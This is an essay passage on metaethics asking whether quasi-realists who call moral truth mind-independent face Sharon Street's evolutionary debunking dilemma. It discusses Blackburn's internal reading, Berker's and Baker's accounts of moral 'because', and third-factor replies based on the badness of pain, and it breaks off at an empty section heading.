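# Do quasi-realists who call moral truth mind-independent face the Darwinian dilemma?

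## Realists, quasi-realists and constructivists about value

Quasi-realism is a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true and how people could know it. Its main defenders, Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, hold that a person who calls cruelty wrong is voicing an attitude towards it. They also hold that cruelty really is wrong, and that it would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it. In 2006 Sharon Street published an evolutionary argument against moral realists, who believe in moral truths independent of what anyone feels or thinks. She has since argued that quasi-realists who call moral truth mind-independent face the same problem. Whether she is right depends on exactly what each party believes. The parties are easy to confuse because in ordinary conversation they would all say much the same things about cruelty.

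First-order claims are claims within ethics, such as "cruelty is wrong" or "everyone should give a tenth of their income to charity". People can argue about these without a theory of what wrongness is. Metaethical claims are about the nature of ethics itself, for instance that moral sentences describe facts, or that there are no moral facts for them to describe. Some first-order claims can look metaethical. A preference utilitarian thinks that the right act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences, so in her view the rightness of an act depends on people's attitudes. This is still a first-order view about which acts are right. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard seminar, explains that she counts as a realist or an antirealist according to whether she thinks the principle itself also depends on anyone's attitudes.

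### Describing, reporting and expressing

For a realist, someone who says "cruelty is wrong" is describing cruelty. In Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023), the realist character compares a wrong act to one with a notice hanging on it that forbids it, which no human put there. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines normative realism as the view that at least some truths about value or reasons hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Her term "evaluative attitudes" covers desires, approval and disapproval, the unreflective sense that one thing counts in favour of another, and judgements about what is good or what there is reason to do.

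The word "all" matters in the definition because almost everyone agrees that a person can be wrong in a particular moral judgement. Street imagines a man who thinks that a stranger's membership of some "out-group" is a reason to treat the stranger worse. An antirealist can call him mistaken if this judgement would not survive reflective equilibrium, the state he would reach by adjusting his judgements until they fitted together. The judgement would then conflict with the rest of his values. Realists go further and believe in truths that hold whatever our whole set of attitudes is, even after the best reflection we could manage.

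Street uses Hitler as an example. Realists think that, given what he valued, he was depraved whatever stance he or anyone else took on the matter. His depravity still depends on his attitudes in one way, since he would not have been depraved had he valued peace and universal human rights. Realists disagree about what sort of fact his depravity is. Non-naturalists think moral facts are a distinct kind of fact and cause nothing, while naturalists identify them with facts of the sort that science studies. Street aims her argument at all non-naturalists and some naturalists.

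The simplest form of subjectivism also holds that the speaker is describing something, namely herself. "Cruelty is wrong" means "I disapprove of cruelty", and it is true if she does disapprove. This has awkward results. Sincere speakers would hardly ever make moral mistakes, since people mostly know what they disapprove of. And if Ann calls cruelty wrong while Ben calls it fine, they don't contradict each other, because each has accurately reported their own attitude.

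Expressivists deny that moral sentences report the speaker's attitudes. In their view, a moral sentence gets its meaning from the attitude that speakers express with it, not from any fact it describes, whether about cruelty or about themselves. Outside ethics, someone who says "ouch" expresses pain, while someone who tells a doctor "my back has hurt since Tuesday" reports it. The report could be false, but it makes no sense to call "ouch" false, even when it is insincere. On the expressivist account, Ann is not giving information about her psychology when she condemns cruelty, though a listener can pick some up. She and Ben therefore really do disagree, roughly as two parents do when they want to send their child to different schools, a comparison Blackburn's expressivist also uses. They can weigh considerations and try to persuade each other.

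### Earning the word "true"

Early expressivists accepted that this view has drawbacks. Schwarz points out in *Lewis on Quasi-Realism* that the old-fashioned kind of expressivism in A. J. Ayer's 1936 work makes it false to say "it is true that eating people is wrong". Yet people say such things all the time. They also say "if lying is wrong, so is breaking promises" without thereby condemning lying. An expressivist who treats "lying is wrong" as a boo for lying seems unable to explain what those words mean after "if". Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem.

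Quasi-realists start from expressivism and try to earn the right to talk about morality as realists do. Blackburn argues that we use conditionals to check whether a set of attitudes is coherent. If a politician refuses to lie but happily breaks promises, his attitudes are incoherent, and we can challenge him by saying "if lying is wrong, so is breaking promises". Blackburn's other example is a football fan who sneers at Tottenham. The fan cannot put a sneer after "if", but he can say that if Tottenham sucks, Everton is even worse, and nobody concludes from this that sucking is a mysterious property of football clubs. Philosophers have long disputed whether this account works for every logical construction.

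Quasi-realists account for talk of moral truth through minimalism about truth, the view that calling a claim true adds nothing of substance to making the claim. If Ann is willing to say that cruelty is wrong, she needs no further justification to say that it is true, or a fact, that cruelty is wrong. Milo (1995), in *Contractarian Constructivism*, says that such a speaker is just endorsing the attitude that the original sentence expressed. Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022), in *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, reason that murder is wrong, so it is true that murder is wrong, so there are moral truths. Each step stays within ethics. A realist who expected the last step to introduce a new kind of object will be dissatisfied, and the quasi-realist will reply that ordinary speakers never required one.

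Quasi-realists treat error the same way. To say that Ben is wrong about cruelty is to reject his attitude, and Ann can do that without first consulting a realm of moral facts. In Blackburn's example, if he thinks that people ought to give at least ten per cent of their income to charity and someone else thinks they need not, then he thinks the other person is wrong. A relativist may call both of them right, but Blackburn regards this as dodging the issue, because the relativist still has not said whether people ought to give the ten per cent. This account of error lets the quasi-realist avoid the subjectivist's awkward results. It also means that we can no longer tell a realist from a quasi-realist by their use of the words "true" and "mistaken".

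Sinclair and Chamberlain describe a general method in which the quasi-realist takes something that ordinary moralisers assume and looks for a reading of it that does not presuppose realism. He then shows that an expressivist can accept it on that reading. For example, ordinary moralisers assume that people have moral beliefs. A "robust" belief is a state whose function is to represent how the world is, and expressivists deny that moral judgements express such states. A "minimal" belief is a stance that has logical consequences and that people can dispute, support or undermine. Expressivists can accept that people have moral beliefs in the minimal sense, and they think ordinary speakers are likelier to have this sense in mind because it is less theoretical.

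Blackburn defines the quasi-realist as someone who starts from an anti-realist position and gradually becomes able to "mimic the intellectual practices supposedly definitive of realism". Sinclair and Chamberlain stress that the quasi-realist mimics the practices, not realism itself. Blackburn wants to vindicate what people do when they argue about right and wrong, but not the realist's theory of what they are doing. According to Sinclair and Chamberlain, the quasi-realist answers the metaphysical question of what the realist's property of goodness is like by saying that there is no such property.

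David Lewis doubted that the project could stop there. If a quasi-realist echoes everything a realist says, including the theory, it is hard to see how they differ, except perhaps that the quasi-realist is only pretending to believe the theory. Blackburn replied in 2005 that he had meant to vindicate only the practice, not mistaken philosophical theories about it. Schwarz thinks practice and theory are harder to separate than this reply suggests. Blackburn wants to keep sentences like "eating people has the property of being wrong" and "we can recognize whether an act is wrong". He also accepts that whoever recognizes an act as wrong is bound to be against it. Together these seem to lead easily to the claim that there are properties that inevitably move us once we detect them, which sounds like theory. A quasi-realist could reject that inference, or could read "property" and "recognize" as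 thinly as he reads "true", which would make the conclusion thin as well.

Dreier (2018), in *The real and the quasi-real*, surveys several ways to distinguish realists from quasi-realists, including tests based on what moral facts explain. He concludes that different ways of drawing the line suit different purposes. That seems sensible, but it means that nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a sentence like "wrongness is independent of our attitudes" belongs to moral practice or to a theory about that practice.

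### Street's alternative

Street rejects realism, but she is a constructivist rather than an expressivist. Sebo (2009) explains in *What is Constructivism?* that constructivists agree with expressivists that morality rests on evaluative attitudes, but take moral discourse to be cognitive, meaning that it consists of claims that are true or false, and think attitudes make those claims true or false. "Constructivism" is also a name for some first-order theories. John Rawls, for example, derived principles of justice from a hypothetical choice among citizens he assumed to be free and equal. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, contrasts this with Street's view, which takes no value for granted in this way and leaves each of an agent's values open to scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other values.

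According to Humean constructivism, what an agent has reason to do depends on what follows from that agent's own values together with the facts. In Street's example, Ann judges that she has conclusive reason to be in Rome immediately, and the only way to get there in time is the one available flight. *Applications in Metaethics* argues that nobody can judge, at the same time and in full awareness, that she must get to Rome immediately, that flying is the only way to do it, and that she has no reason to board a plane. A person who said all three would not count as thinking that she had to be in Rome. So, by Ann's own lights, she has reason to take the flight. This holds even if she has never heard of the flight, because the means depend on the facts about transport and not on her beliefs about them. For Street, there is nothing more to having a reason than this, so Ann has reason to take the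 flight.

When values conflict, the account needs a way to choose between them. The handout gives the case of Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the chili and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. Unknown to her, the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street's answer is that the deeper value takes priority, and a value's depth depends on how strongly Beth holds it and how central it is to everything else she values. Presumably, then, Beth should not eat the chili.

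If calling cruelty wrong implies that people have reason to refrain from it, a Humean constructivist must ask whether each person's reason follows from that person's values. For most people it surely does. Street denies that it must follow for every possible agent. She takes herself to differ here from Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist who holds that moral requirements follow from any agent's point of view. An agent with cruel but coherent values is therefore a hard case for Street.

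The Rome argument has a weak spot too. Suppose Ann judges that Ben has conclusive reason to be in Rome. By Ann's lights, then, Ben has reason to fly. But no one would infer that Ben really does have a reason to fly, since it was only Ann's opinion that he should go. According to the handout, the step from "by her own lights" to "she has a reason" also depends on a substantive normative intuition, which is a first-order claim. Street denies relying on any, and says she is only analysing what valuing involves. The objection looks strong, because the two arguments are the same until the last step, yet only the original has a believable conclusion. If the objection succeeds, Street has as much difficulty as Blackburn in separating metaethics from ethics.

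Still, Street's view has an advantage in accounting for evolution. She counts Lewis as an antirealist because he says that if we had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, there is a good sense in which it would have been true for us to call them values. If value depends on our attitudes in this way, it is not very surprising that attitudes evolution helped to shape should fit it. A realist has to explain why those same attitudes fit truths that don't depend on them. Quasi-realists start from attitudes, as Street does, but they hope to earn the right to say much of what realists say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example that stealing would remain wrong regardless of what people think, which quasi-realists regard as one more moral claim. In 2006 Street set them aside in a note, remarking that they occupied "an uneasy position"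 in her scheme. Do quasi-realists take on the realist's problem of moral knowledge when they call moral truth independent of our attitudes?

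## What it means to say cruelty would be wrong even if we approved of it

To say that cruelty would be wrong even if we approved of it is to deny that if we approved of cruelty, it would be right. An expressivist seems badly placed to deny this. If calling cruelty wrong expresses an attitude, and there is no moral reality behind the attitude, it is hard to see what the wrongness could depend on except us. Sinclair (2008), in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, replies that this confuses moral judgements with moral values. If he suddenly became enthusiastic about torture, he would start to judge that torture is right, because on an expressivist view our moral judgements do follow our attitudes. It doesn't follow that torture would then be right, or that his new judgement would be as good as his old one. His old disapproval was a response to the pain, and torture would still hurt just as much.

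So expressivists need not accept the conditional, but they still have to explain what people mean when they assert or deny it, without appealing to the realist's moral facts. Blackburn treats the conditional as a moral claim, and a bad one. Philosophers call this the internal reading because it treats an apparent dispute about the nature of ethics as one within ethics.

### Blackburn's internal reading

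The reading relies on the idea of a sensibility. In *Postawy sądy*, the Polish text of a 1983 Oxford talk, Blackburn (1986) defines a moral sensibility as a function that takes a belief as input and gives an attitude as output. For example, a woman might believe that a joke will humiliate a colleague and therefore disapprove of telling it. The input can also be something she merely notices, perhaps without being able to say what it is, just as people often can't say what made them laugh. Some sensibilities are coarse, some are rigid and some change from day to day. We have good reason to care about other people's sensibilities because they largely determine how those people treat us, so we form attitudes towards sensibilities too.

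Blackburn thinks moral conditionals express these further attitudes. One of his examples is "if lying makes you feel better, that's fine". Someone who says this endorses moving from believing that a lie has cheered someone up to being content with the lie.

"If we approved of cruelty, cruelty would be right" works the same way. The input is the belief that we approve of cruelty, and the output is approval of cruelty. Anyone who accepts the conditional endorses a sensibility that lets our own approval settle what to approve of. A prison guard might decide whether he may beat a prisoner by asking how he and the other guards feel about beatings. If they are all comfortable with beatings, he concludes that it is all right, without having thought about the prisoner at all. We disapprove of deciding this way because the prisoner's suffering should settle the matter, and we express that disapproval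 when we deny the conditional. Blackburn has called the guard's kind of view absurd and immodest, and in *Spreading the Word* (1984) he says that "nice people" would not endorse such a sensibility.

To show that none of this requires words like "right" and "wrong", Blackburn invents a language that lacks them. Its speakers write H! for "hooray" and B! for "boo". They put bars round an expression to talk about the attitude or belief it expresses, and a semicolon between two such items to say that one goes with the other. "If Tottenham is a good team, so is Arsenal" becomes

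H!( |H!(Tottenham)| ; |H!(Arsenal)| )

which means "hooray for pairing approval of Tottenham with approval of Arsenal". In the same notation, the guard's principle would be roughly

H!( |we approve of cruelty| ; |H!(cruelty)| )

and the quasi-realist boos that pairing.

Sinclair prefers Blackburn's later version of the account, which is based on commitments, a term that covers both beliefs and attitudes. To assert "if P, then Q" is to commit oneself to accepting Q if one comes to accept P, and to rejecting P if one comes to reject Q. Someone who accepts the conditional about cruelty is therefore committed to approving of cruelty if he comes to believe that we approve of it. Someone who denies the conditional refuses to commit herself in this way and is ready to argue with people who reason as the guard does. She goes further than someone who is undecided, as an atheist goes further than an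 agnostic.

### Is the guard wicked or confused?

Nick Zangwill objected in 1994 that the internal reading makes mind-independence too easy to deny. People must be able to misapply moral words, since otherwise there would be nothing to argue about. But nobody could misapply the word "wrong" if applying it were enough to make it correct. Anyone who understands the word must therefore accept that thinking an act wrong doesn't make it wrong. Zangwill would say that a guard who rejected this had failed to grasp a concept. On the internal reading, the guard has a nasty moral view, which people can usually hold while understanding what "wrong" means.

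Sinclair accepts that mind-independence is part of the concept, but argues that it can be a moral commitment too. He imagines Freddy, who uses the word "blad" to express disapproval and thinks his using it is enough to make the use correct. Freddy says that kicking dogs is blad. Asked why, he can only answer that he thinks it is, or that he disapproves of it, and neither answer gives anyone else a reason to disapprove. Faye has a similar word, "bland", but thinks its correct use depends on something other than her using it. She can say that kicking dogs is bland because it hurts them, which might persuade somebody. For expressivists, the point of moral language is to help people coordinate their attitudes and actions so that they can live together. Freddy's word cannot do this, so it isn't a moral word. Anyone who uses moral words must therefore share Faye's commitment, and Sinclair sees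 no reason why that commitment can't be a moral one.

The reply works if moral language has this function, but the claim that it does is a theory about morality, not a moral claim. Sinclair also admits that the reply changes the justification for rejecting Freddy's policy. Blackburn had said that the policy was immodest or less than admirable, whereas the reason is now that nobody could coordinate by following it.

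Zangwill's argument only shows that an act's being wrong doesn't depend on our judging it wrong. Someone who thinks acts are wrong when they make Gordon Brown blush can accept that any judgement of wrongness might be mistaken, including Brown's own. He hasn't misunderstood the word "wrong". He has a silly moral view, and Sinclair uses Blackburn's original account to respond to it. This matters because Street's realists claim that moral truth is independent of all our evaluative attitudes, not just of our moral judgements. A quasi-realist who wants to claim the same will mostly have to argue for it on moral grounds.

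### What would happen if our attitudes changed

Someone who calls the wrongness of cruelty "independent" of our attitudes might mean that cruelty would still be wrong if our attitudes changed, that our attitudes are not what makes it wrong, or that the nature of wrongness has nothing to do with attitudes. People easily confuse these claims, and the internal reading accounts for some of them much better than others.

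The reading was designed for the counterfactual claim that cruelty would be wrong even if we approved of it. When we imagine a society that approves of cruelty, we judge it with the attitudes we have now. Blackburn makes a similar point about time. Someone who says that a thing used to be good but no longer is implies that the thing has changed, and she is giving her present verdict on what it was like before. She doesn't mean that she once approved of it and has stopped.

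In Sinclair's treatment, to deny "if we think cruelty is right, it is right" is only to say that we could think so and be mistaken. Most people believe something slightly stronger, that cruelty would be wrong however many of us approved of it. A quasi-realist can say this too, by endorsing a sensibility that responds to the victim's suffering regardless of how popular cruelty is.

But a subjectivist can also pass this test. Suppose she thinks "wrong" means "disapproved of by us as we actually are". We actually disapprove of cruelty, so her definition makes cruelty wrong even in an imagined world where everybody enjoys it. She therefore agrees that cruelty would be wrong even if we approved of it, although she thinks its wrongness consists entirely in our disapproval.

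Street, too, means more than a counterfactual when she calls truths independent of our attitudes. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, she sometimes means that attitudes do not ground those truths and sometimes that attitudes do not constitute them. Both are claims about what determines a moral fact, in a non-causal sense.

### What makes cruelty wrong

Blackburn meant his reading to cover claims about what moral truths depend on. In "How to Be an Ethical Anti-Realist", he wrote, "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing." *Quasi-Dependence* (Berker 2020) argues that Blackburn has not shown what this talk means. Blackburn treats "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" as equivalent to "if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong", and then reads the second sentence internally, as a moral claim. Berker objects that the two sentences are not equivalent.

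His counterexample adapts one by Michael DePaul. Suppose a simple utilitarianism is true, so that we must always do whatever produces the most happiness, and suppose that a certain act would do so. If the act did not maximise happiness, it would not be our duty, and if it were not our duty, it would not maximise happiness. But it is our duty because it maximises happiness, not the other way round. "Because" must therefore mean more than that a counterfactual holds, since the counterfactuals here hold in both directions and the explanation holds in only one.

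Blackburn could retreat to the weaker claim that "cruelty is wrong because we disapprove of it" implies "cruelty would not be wrong if we didn't disapprove of it". He could then reject the first statement by rejecting the second. Berker doubts even this implication, because a fact can have more than one sufficient explanation. Someone might think that the victim's pain is enough to make cruelty wrong and that our disapproval is also enough. She would expect cruelty to stay wrong if we stopped disapproving, since the pain would remain. She would therefore reject the second statement but still accept the first.

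Berker offers the quasi-realist a repair. Philosophers say that an attitude is "based" on the states of mind that supply a person's reasons for it. In this proposal, a speaker who says that kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain expresses her disapproval of kicking dogs together with the belief on which she bases it. Someone who says that cruelty is wrong because we disapprove of it would then express disapproval of cruelty based on the belief that we disapprove of it. Quasi-realists don't have that state of mind and think badly of it, so they can reject the sentence as Blackburn wanted.

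The proposal can also answer a subtler objection, which grants that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them but holds that their pain counts because we love them. On Berker's account, someone who makes this objection is describing a person who disapproves of kicking dogs because it hurts them, and who disapproves for that reason because she believes that we love dogs. A quasi-realist can say that his own disapproval doesn't depend on that belief, and that it shouldn't.

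But Berker sees a problem with his own repair. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The question here is whether cruelty is wrong because we disapprove of it, or whether we disapprove of it because it is wrong. Quasi-realists can now reject the first option, and presumably they would like to accept the second. But expressivists hold that to believe cruelty is wrong is to disapprove of it, so "I disapprove of cruelty because it is wrong" seems to mean "I disapprove of cruelty because I disapprove of it", which is not what anyone means by it.

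Allan Gibbard and Gideon Rosen suggested to Berker that quasi-realists should refuse the choice. On their suggestion, we disapprove of cruelty because of the pain, and its wrongness need not be an intermediate step. Blackburn's quasi-realist says something similar about the horrors of the concentration camps. He says that he and the expressivist are revolted directly by what was done, while the realist must first consult a separate world of duties and permissions. Berker answers that even if people ought never to say "I disapprove because it is wrong", they would mean something if they did. I think he is right, since the sentence can be informative. In one of his examples, a man says that he disapproves of kicking dogs because it is wrong, when he is actually trying to please his wife, who likes dogs. The man is mistaken about his motives, and an account on which he is merely repeating himself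 leaves out that mistake.

Baker (2021), in *If You're Quasi-Explaining, You're Quasi-Losing*, argues that Berker's repair fails earlier, because people often base one moral attitude on another in the reverse of the order in which they explain moral claims. A Kantian may come to accept that treating people merely as means is wrong on the grounds that this would explain why lying, theft and promise-breaking are wrong. Her disapproval of using people then rests partly on her disapproval of lying. On Berker's account, she should therefore say that using people is wrong because lying is wrong, whereas Kantians think that lying is wrong because it uses people.

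Baker proposes that a moral "because" usually explains by generalising, and borrows an example from Marc Lange's work on mathematics. Typing any row, column or diagonal of the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator keypad, and then typing it backwards, gives one of sixteen numbers, such as 123321 or 147741, all of which are divisible by 37. One could prove this by doing sixteen divisions and still wonder why it was true. But each number has the digits a, a+d, a+2d, a+2d, a+d, a, where a is the first digit and d is the step between digits. The number therefore equals 111111a + 12210d, or 1221(91a + 10d), and 1221 is 37 × 33. This proof explains the result because it derives one property the numbers share, divisibility by 37, from another, their pattern of digits.

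"Lying is wrong because it treats people merely as means" likewise conveys a short argument: lying treats people merely as means, anything that does so is wrong, and therefore lying is wrong. The speaker expresses whatever state of mind people express when they give such an argument. Expressivists already need an account of moral arguments because of the Frege–Geach problem, so Baker thinks they don't need a separate one for "because". The explanation also doesn't work in reverse. Someone who asks why lying treats people merely as means normally wants to know what such treatment consists in, and "because it is wrong" doesn't tell her.

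On the internal reading, Baker's account takes the claim that cruelty is wrong because we disapprove of it to rely on a general principle, perhaps that whatever we disapprove of is wrong. A quasi-realist can reject this first-order principle by pointing to harmless things that people have disapproved of. Baker's account also counts the view that pain and disapproval are each enough to make an act wrong as one on which wrongness depends on our attitudes. His reading of "because" therefore suits Blackburn better than Blackburn's own. It doesn't automatically solve the *Euthyphro* difficulty, because "I disapprove of cruelty because it is wrong" explains why someone has an attitude, while Baker's principles explain why acts are right or wrong.

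### What wrongness is

Carrie Jenkins argued in 2005 that quasi-realists would still leave out the kind of independence that realists care about. She distinguishes what it takes for something to be wrong from what it is for it to be wrong, and illustrates this with humour. The television character Blackadder may need to break into a goblin song before he is funny, but his being funny consists in his making us laugh. Similarly, on the internal reading, what it takes for an act to be wrong is suffering, or something else about the act, but being wrong might still be, by its nature, a matter of how we respond.

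Sinclair has two replies. First, he doubts that ordinary people have any view on what it is for an act to be wrong, and a quasi-realist only has to make sense of what ordinary people assume. Second, if he must answer the question, he would say that an act is wrong when the standards of our shared practice of coordination warrant a certain negative attitude towards it. Under those standards, we look at the act, not at our reactions, so wrongness is unlike funniness. He concedes that this answer comes from outside ethics and that here the internal reading "is not enough".

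The first reply seems safer to me because the second raises the question of where the standards come from. If the standards are whatever helps creatures like us live together, a critic will say that wrongness still depends on us indirectly. Sinclair could treat this as another moral question and say that good standards wouldn't change with our tastes, but that answer would again be a claim within ethics.

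Baker instead holds that real properties ground others or have grounds themselves, whereas moral properties are "quasireal" and do neither. In this sense, neither our attitudes nor the victim's pain grounds the wrongness of cruelty. A quasi-realist who accepts this can still say that cruelty is wrong because it hurts, if he understands "because" in Baker's way. But he can't agree with a realist that moral facts exist independently of us, because he thinks there are no facts of that kind, whether dependent on us or independent.

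One might object that the internal reading changes the subject. Most people who write about moral mind-independence take it to be a claim about the nature of morality. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* says that realism about something has traditionally meant that it exists in a mind-independent way. If the claim is really a moral one, these writers have made a rather obvious mistake about their own topic. A quasi-realist would have to explain why they keep making it and why ordinary speakers don't notice that they are moralising, and an explanation invented only for this purpose would not be convincing.

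I think the quasi-realist can answer most of this by saying that the same words express two different claims. Philosophers who define realism are usually talking about what moral facts are like, and they are not mistaken about what they mean. A parent who tells a child that bullying is wrong "even if all your friends think it's funny" is telling the child to think about the victim, so the internal reading fits her claim well. People might mistake her claim for a theory about ethics because, unlike most moral claims, it is very general, hardly anyone disputes it, and, if Sinclair is right, nobody could take part in moral discussion without accepting it. But this answer leaves the philosophers' question open, and the quasi-realist cannot then settle it by saying that nice people don't reason like the guard.

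On this reading, quasi-realists can consistently and sincerely say that cruelty would be wrong even if we all approved of it. The reading doesn't show that we are any good at recognising such truths. Sinclair treats "circular" in the same way as "wrong". To say that thinking a plate is circular doesn't make it circular is to reject a way of forming beliefs about shape in which we consult only our existing beliefs about shape. But we favour ways of forming beliefs about shape that are likely to produce beliefs that match the plate, whereas Sinclair says we favour ways of forming moral attitudes that help us coordinate. Moral attitudes could help us coordinate without our being right about very much.

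People who admired cruelty could also use the internal reading. They might say that mercy would be contemptible even if everyone came to love it, and they might look down on anyone who let popular opinion decide the question. Each side would call the other mistaken, and the reading doesn't explain why we, rather than they, should have ended up with the right attitudes.

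## Street's Darwinian dilemma for moral realism

If cruelty is wrong whatever anyone feels about it, realists must also explain how we, unlike the people who admire cruelty, came to have the right feelings. In her 2006 paper, Street argues that they have no believable explanation, because natural selection did so much to shape our values and it works by reproductive success. Her claim is that certain philosophical conclusions follow if the evolutionary facts are roughly as she supposes. She is sceptical about the details of her own evolutionary story but thinks its outlines are secure enough. Most of her critics grant the story and dispute what follows from it.

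### How natural selection shaped what we value

Street expects natural selection to have put heavy pressure on what our ancestors valued, because some values would leave a creature with few descendants. For example, a creature that took danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would soon die, and one that saw kinship as a reason to attack would kill its own young.

Human values are much as this would lead us to expect. Across times and cultures, people tend to think that they have reason to do what keeps them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Street describes opposite judgements that hardly anyone makes, such as that we owe more to strangers than to our children, or that altruists deserve punishment. Biologists can explain the usual judgements partly through kin selection, in which genes spread because their carriers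 help relatives who share them, and partly through reciprocal altruism, in which animals gain by helping those who will help them back. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them.

Street thinks our ancestors inherited unreflective tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks. Language and reflection came later, and people now endorse some of these tendencies and fight others. She doesn't think we inherit moral beliefs themselves, such as the belief that "one ought to help those who help you", which probably depend more on upbringing than on genes. She only needs to claim that if the tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been different too, in roughly corresponding ways. For example, male lions often kill cubs that are not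 their own, and the mothers mate with them soon afterwards. If we had evolved like lions, our moral views about family would presumably have fit that behaviour.

### If evolution had nothing to do with moral truth

The realist now has to say whether this influence had anything to do with the independent moral truths. If it didn't, letting natural selection shape our values was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. People could conceivably have valued a vast number of different things, so it would be an enormous coincidence if natural selection had happened to push us towards the ones that really are valuable. Without that coincidence, most of our evaluative judgements are probably false.

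Street treats this conclusion as too far-fetched to accept, but Berker (2014) points out in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* that she doesn't argue against it. So her argument shows at most that either realism is false or we know very little about value.

People have been correcting their values by argument for thousands of years, and Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal. But anyone who questions one value has to rely on others, and evolution shaped those too. For example, a man might stop favouring his own group because he has come to think that suffering matters equally whoever suffers, but that conviction also grew out of evolved tendencies, perhaps sympathy for his own kin. If our starting values were mostly wrong, we have been using some errors to correct others, which could make our values more consistent without making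 them any truer.

Street argues that this doesn't count against science, even though scientists also test their beliefs against other beliefs, because we can explain why our factual beliefs started out fairly accurate. Animals that failed to notice fires and predators got burned or eaten, and we can't give this explanation without mentioning those dangers. Realists need the same kind of explanation for our beliefs about value.

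### If evolution led us to moral truth

Realists might say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise what they had reason to do, which Street calls the tracking account. Derek Parfit suggested to her that natural selection might have favoured our ability to respond to reasons as it favoured speed in cheetahs and long necks in giraffes. But the tracking account is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. On her adaptive-link account, evaluative judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce because they linked circumstances to useful responses, whether or not the judgements were true. Other such links include the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface and the mechanism that shuts a Venus flytrap on an insect.

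The tracking account and the adaptive-link account differ on why people judge that one should care for one's children. On the tracking account, this judgement is true, and the ancestors who grasped its truth left more descendants. On the adaptive-link account, ancestors who made the judgement tended to care for their children, so more of their children survived. The adaptive-link account is simpler because it makes no assumption about whether the judgement is true. It is also clearer, because the tracking account leaves obscure how grasping the truth helped anyone beyond leading them to care for their children. Noticing a predator can save an animal from being eaten, but a non-natural moral truth poses no such danger. Detecting truths isn't always useful, either. Most animals would gain nothing from sensing the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the organs for it would use up energy.

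The adaptive-link account also explains judgements that most realists reject. Many people feel inclined to treat outsiders worse, and a realist who thinks this wrong cannot explain the inclination as the perception of a moral truth. Street can say that favouring one's own group tended to direct help towards relatives and people likely to return it. She can also explain why people lack some possible values. Nobody thinks that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it, and our ancestors would have gained nothing by thinking so.

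Berker finds the adaptive-link account too simple. If judgements were useful only because they motivated people, natural selection could have produced the motives without the judgements. Some judgements also have no obvious effect on motivation, such as the judgement that an act is permissible but not required. Street suggests in a note that judgements are more flexible than reflexes, but she doesn't develop the point. Berker's complaints show that the evolutionary explanation needs more detail. They would help the tracking account only if that detail had to include moral truths, and he gives no reason to think it must.

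Realists could instead compare moral knowledge to astrophysics, which is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. Street replies that astrophysics extends a more basic ability to find out about our surroundings, whose evolution we can explain. If moral knowledge extends a basic ability to grasp moral truths, realists must explain how that ability evolved. If moral knowledge arose by accident from something unrelated to moral truth, we have been lucky again. Street thinks such an accident is about as likely as the human eye being a side effect of something else.

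### Pain as a third factor

Street claims that a realist who sees any connection between evolution and moral truth must accept the tracking account. According to Berker, she overlooks the possibility that natural selection may have led our judgements to match the moral truth for some reason other than that true judgements were useful. Two things can match because something else is responsible for both. Suppose Ann decides to stay home sick tomorrow and tells Ben. His belief that she will stay home doesn't make her do it, and her staying home tomorrow can't cause a belief he has today. His belief turns out true because Ann's decision led both to the belief and to her staying home.

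A third-factor explanation applies this idea to value by identifying an ordinary fact that both leads us to make a judgement and makes that judgement true. Robert Nozick suggested something like it in 1981. David Enoch's version assumes that survival is good, and quasi-realists have since offered their own versions. Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* develops the most detailed version, which assumes that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad.

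Our ancestors avoided injuries more carefully if the injuries hurt, so creatures that felt pain when they broke a leg left more offspring. Because broken legs hurt us, we came to judge them bad. And because pain is bad, a broken leg is bad for the person who has one. By making the injury painful, natural selection both led us to the judgement and helped to make it true. On this view, the badness of pain is an independent truth that natural selection didn't create and our ancestors never had to perceive. Skarsaune calls this match between judgement and truth a "pre-established harmony". He gives the same account of pleasure in food, sex, social status and the welfare of one's children.

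The explanation covers only the values that we acquired through pleasure and pain. Skarsaune thinks that our other evolved tendencies have a weaker influence on us. Christian ethics rejects repaying harm with harm, Nietzsche and some of his followers rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject the idea that outsiders count for less. But a tendency that some people have overcome may still strongly influence everyone else. The explanation is also incomplete for morality. Skarsaune assumes that pain is bad for the person who suffers it, which gives the victim of cruelty a reason to escape. To explain how we know that cruelty is wrong, a realist also has to assume that one person's pain gives other people reasons.

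Street anticipated the appeal to pain in 2006 and asked what makes a sensation painful. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If they are still in pain, it is hard to see why that pain is bad for them. If a sensation is painful only when the person is averse to it, its badness depends partly on an attitude, and realists were supposed to believe in values that don't depend on attitudes. Skarsaune replies that realists never meant to rule out dependence on attitudes of this sort. Parfit counts disliking a sensation as part of what makes it painful, Nagel says something similar about aversion, and both are realists about the badness of pain. They mean that a person's pain is bad even if she judges that it isn't. Skarsaune seems right, because it could be true, whatever anyone thinks, that it is bad to have sensations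 one can't stand.

### What the two sides may assume

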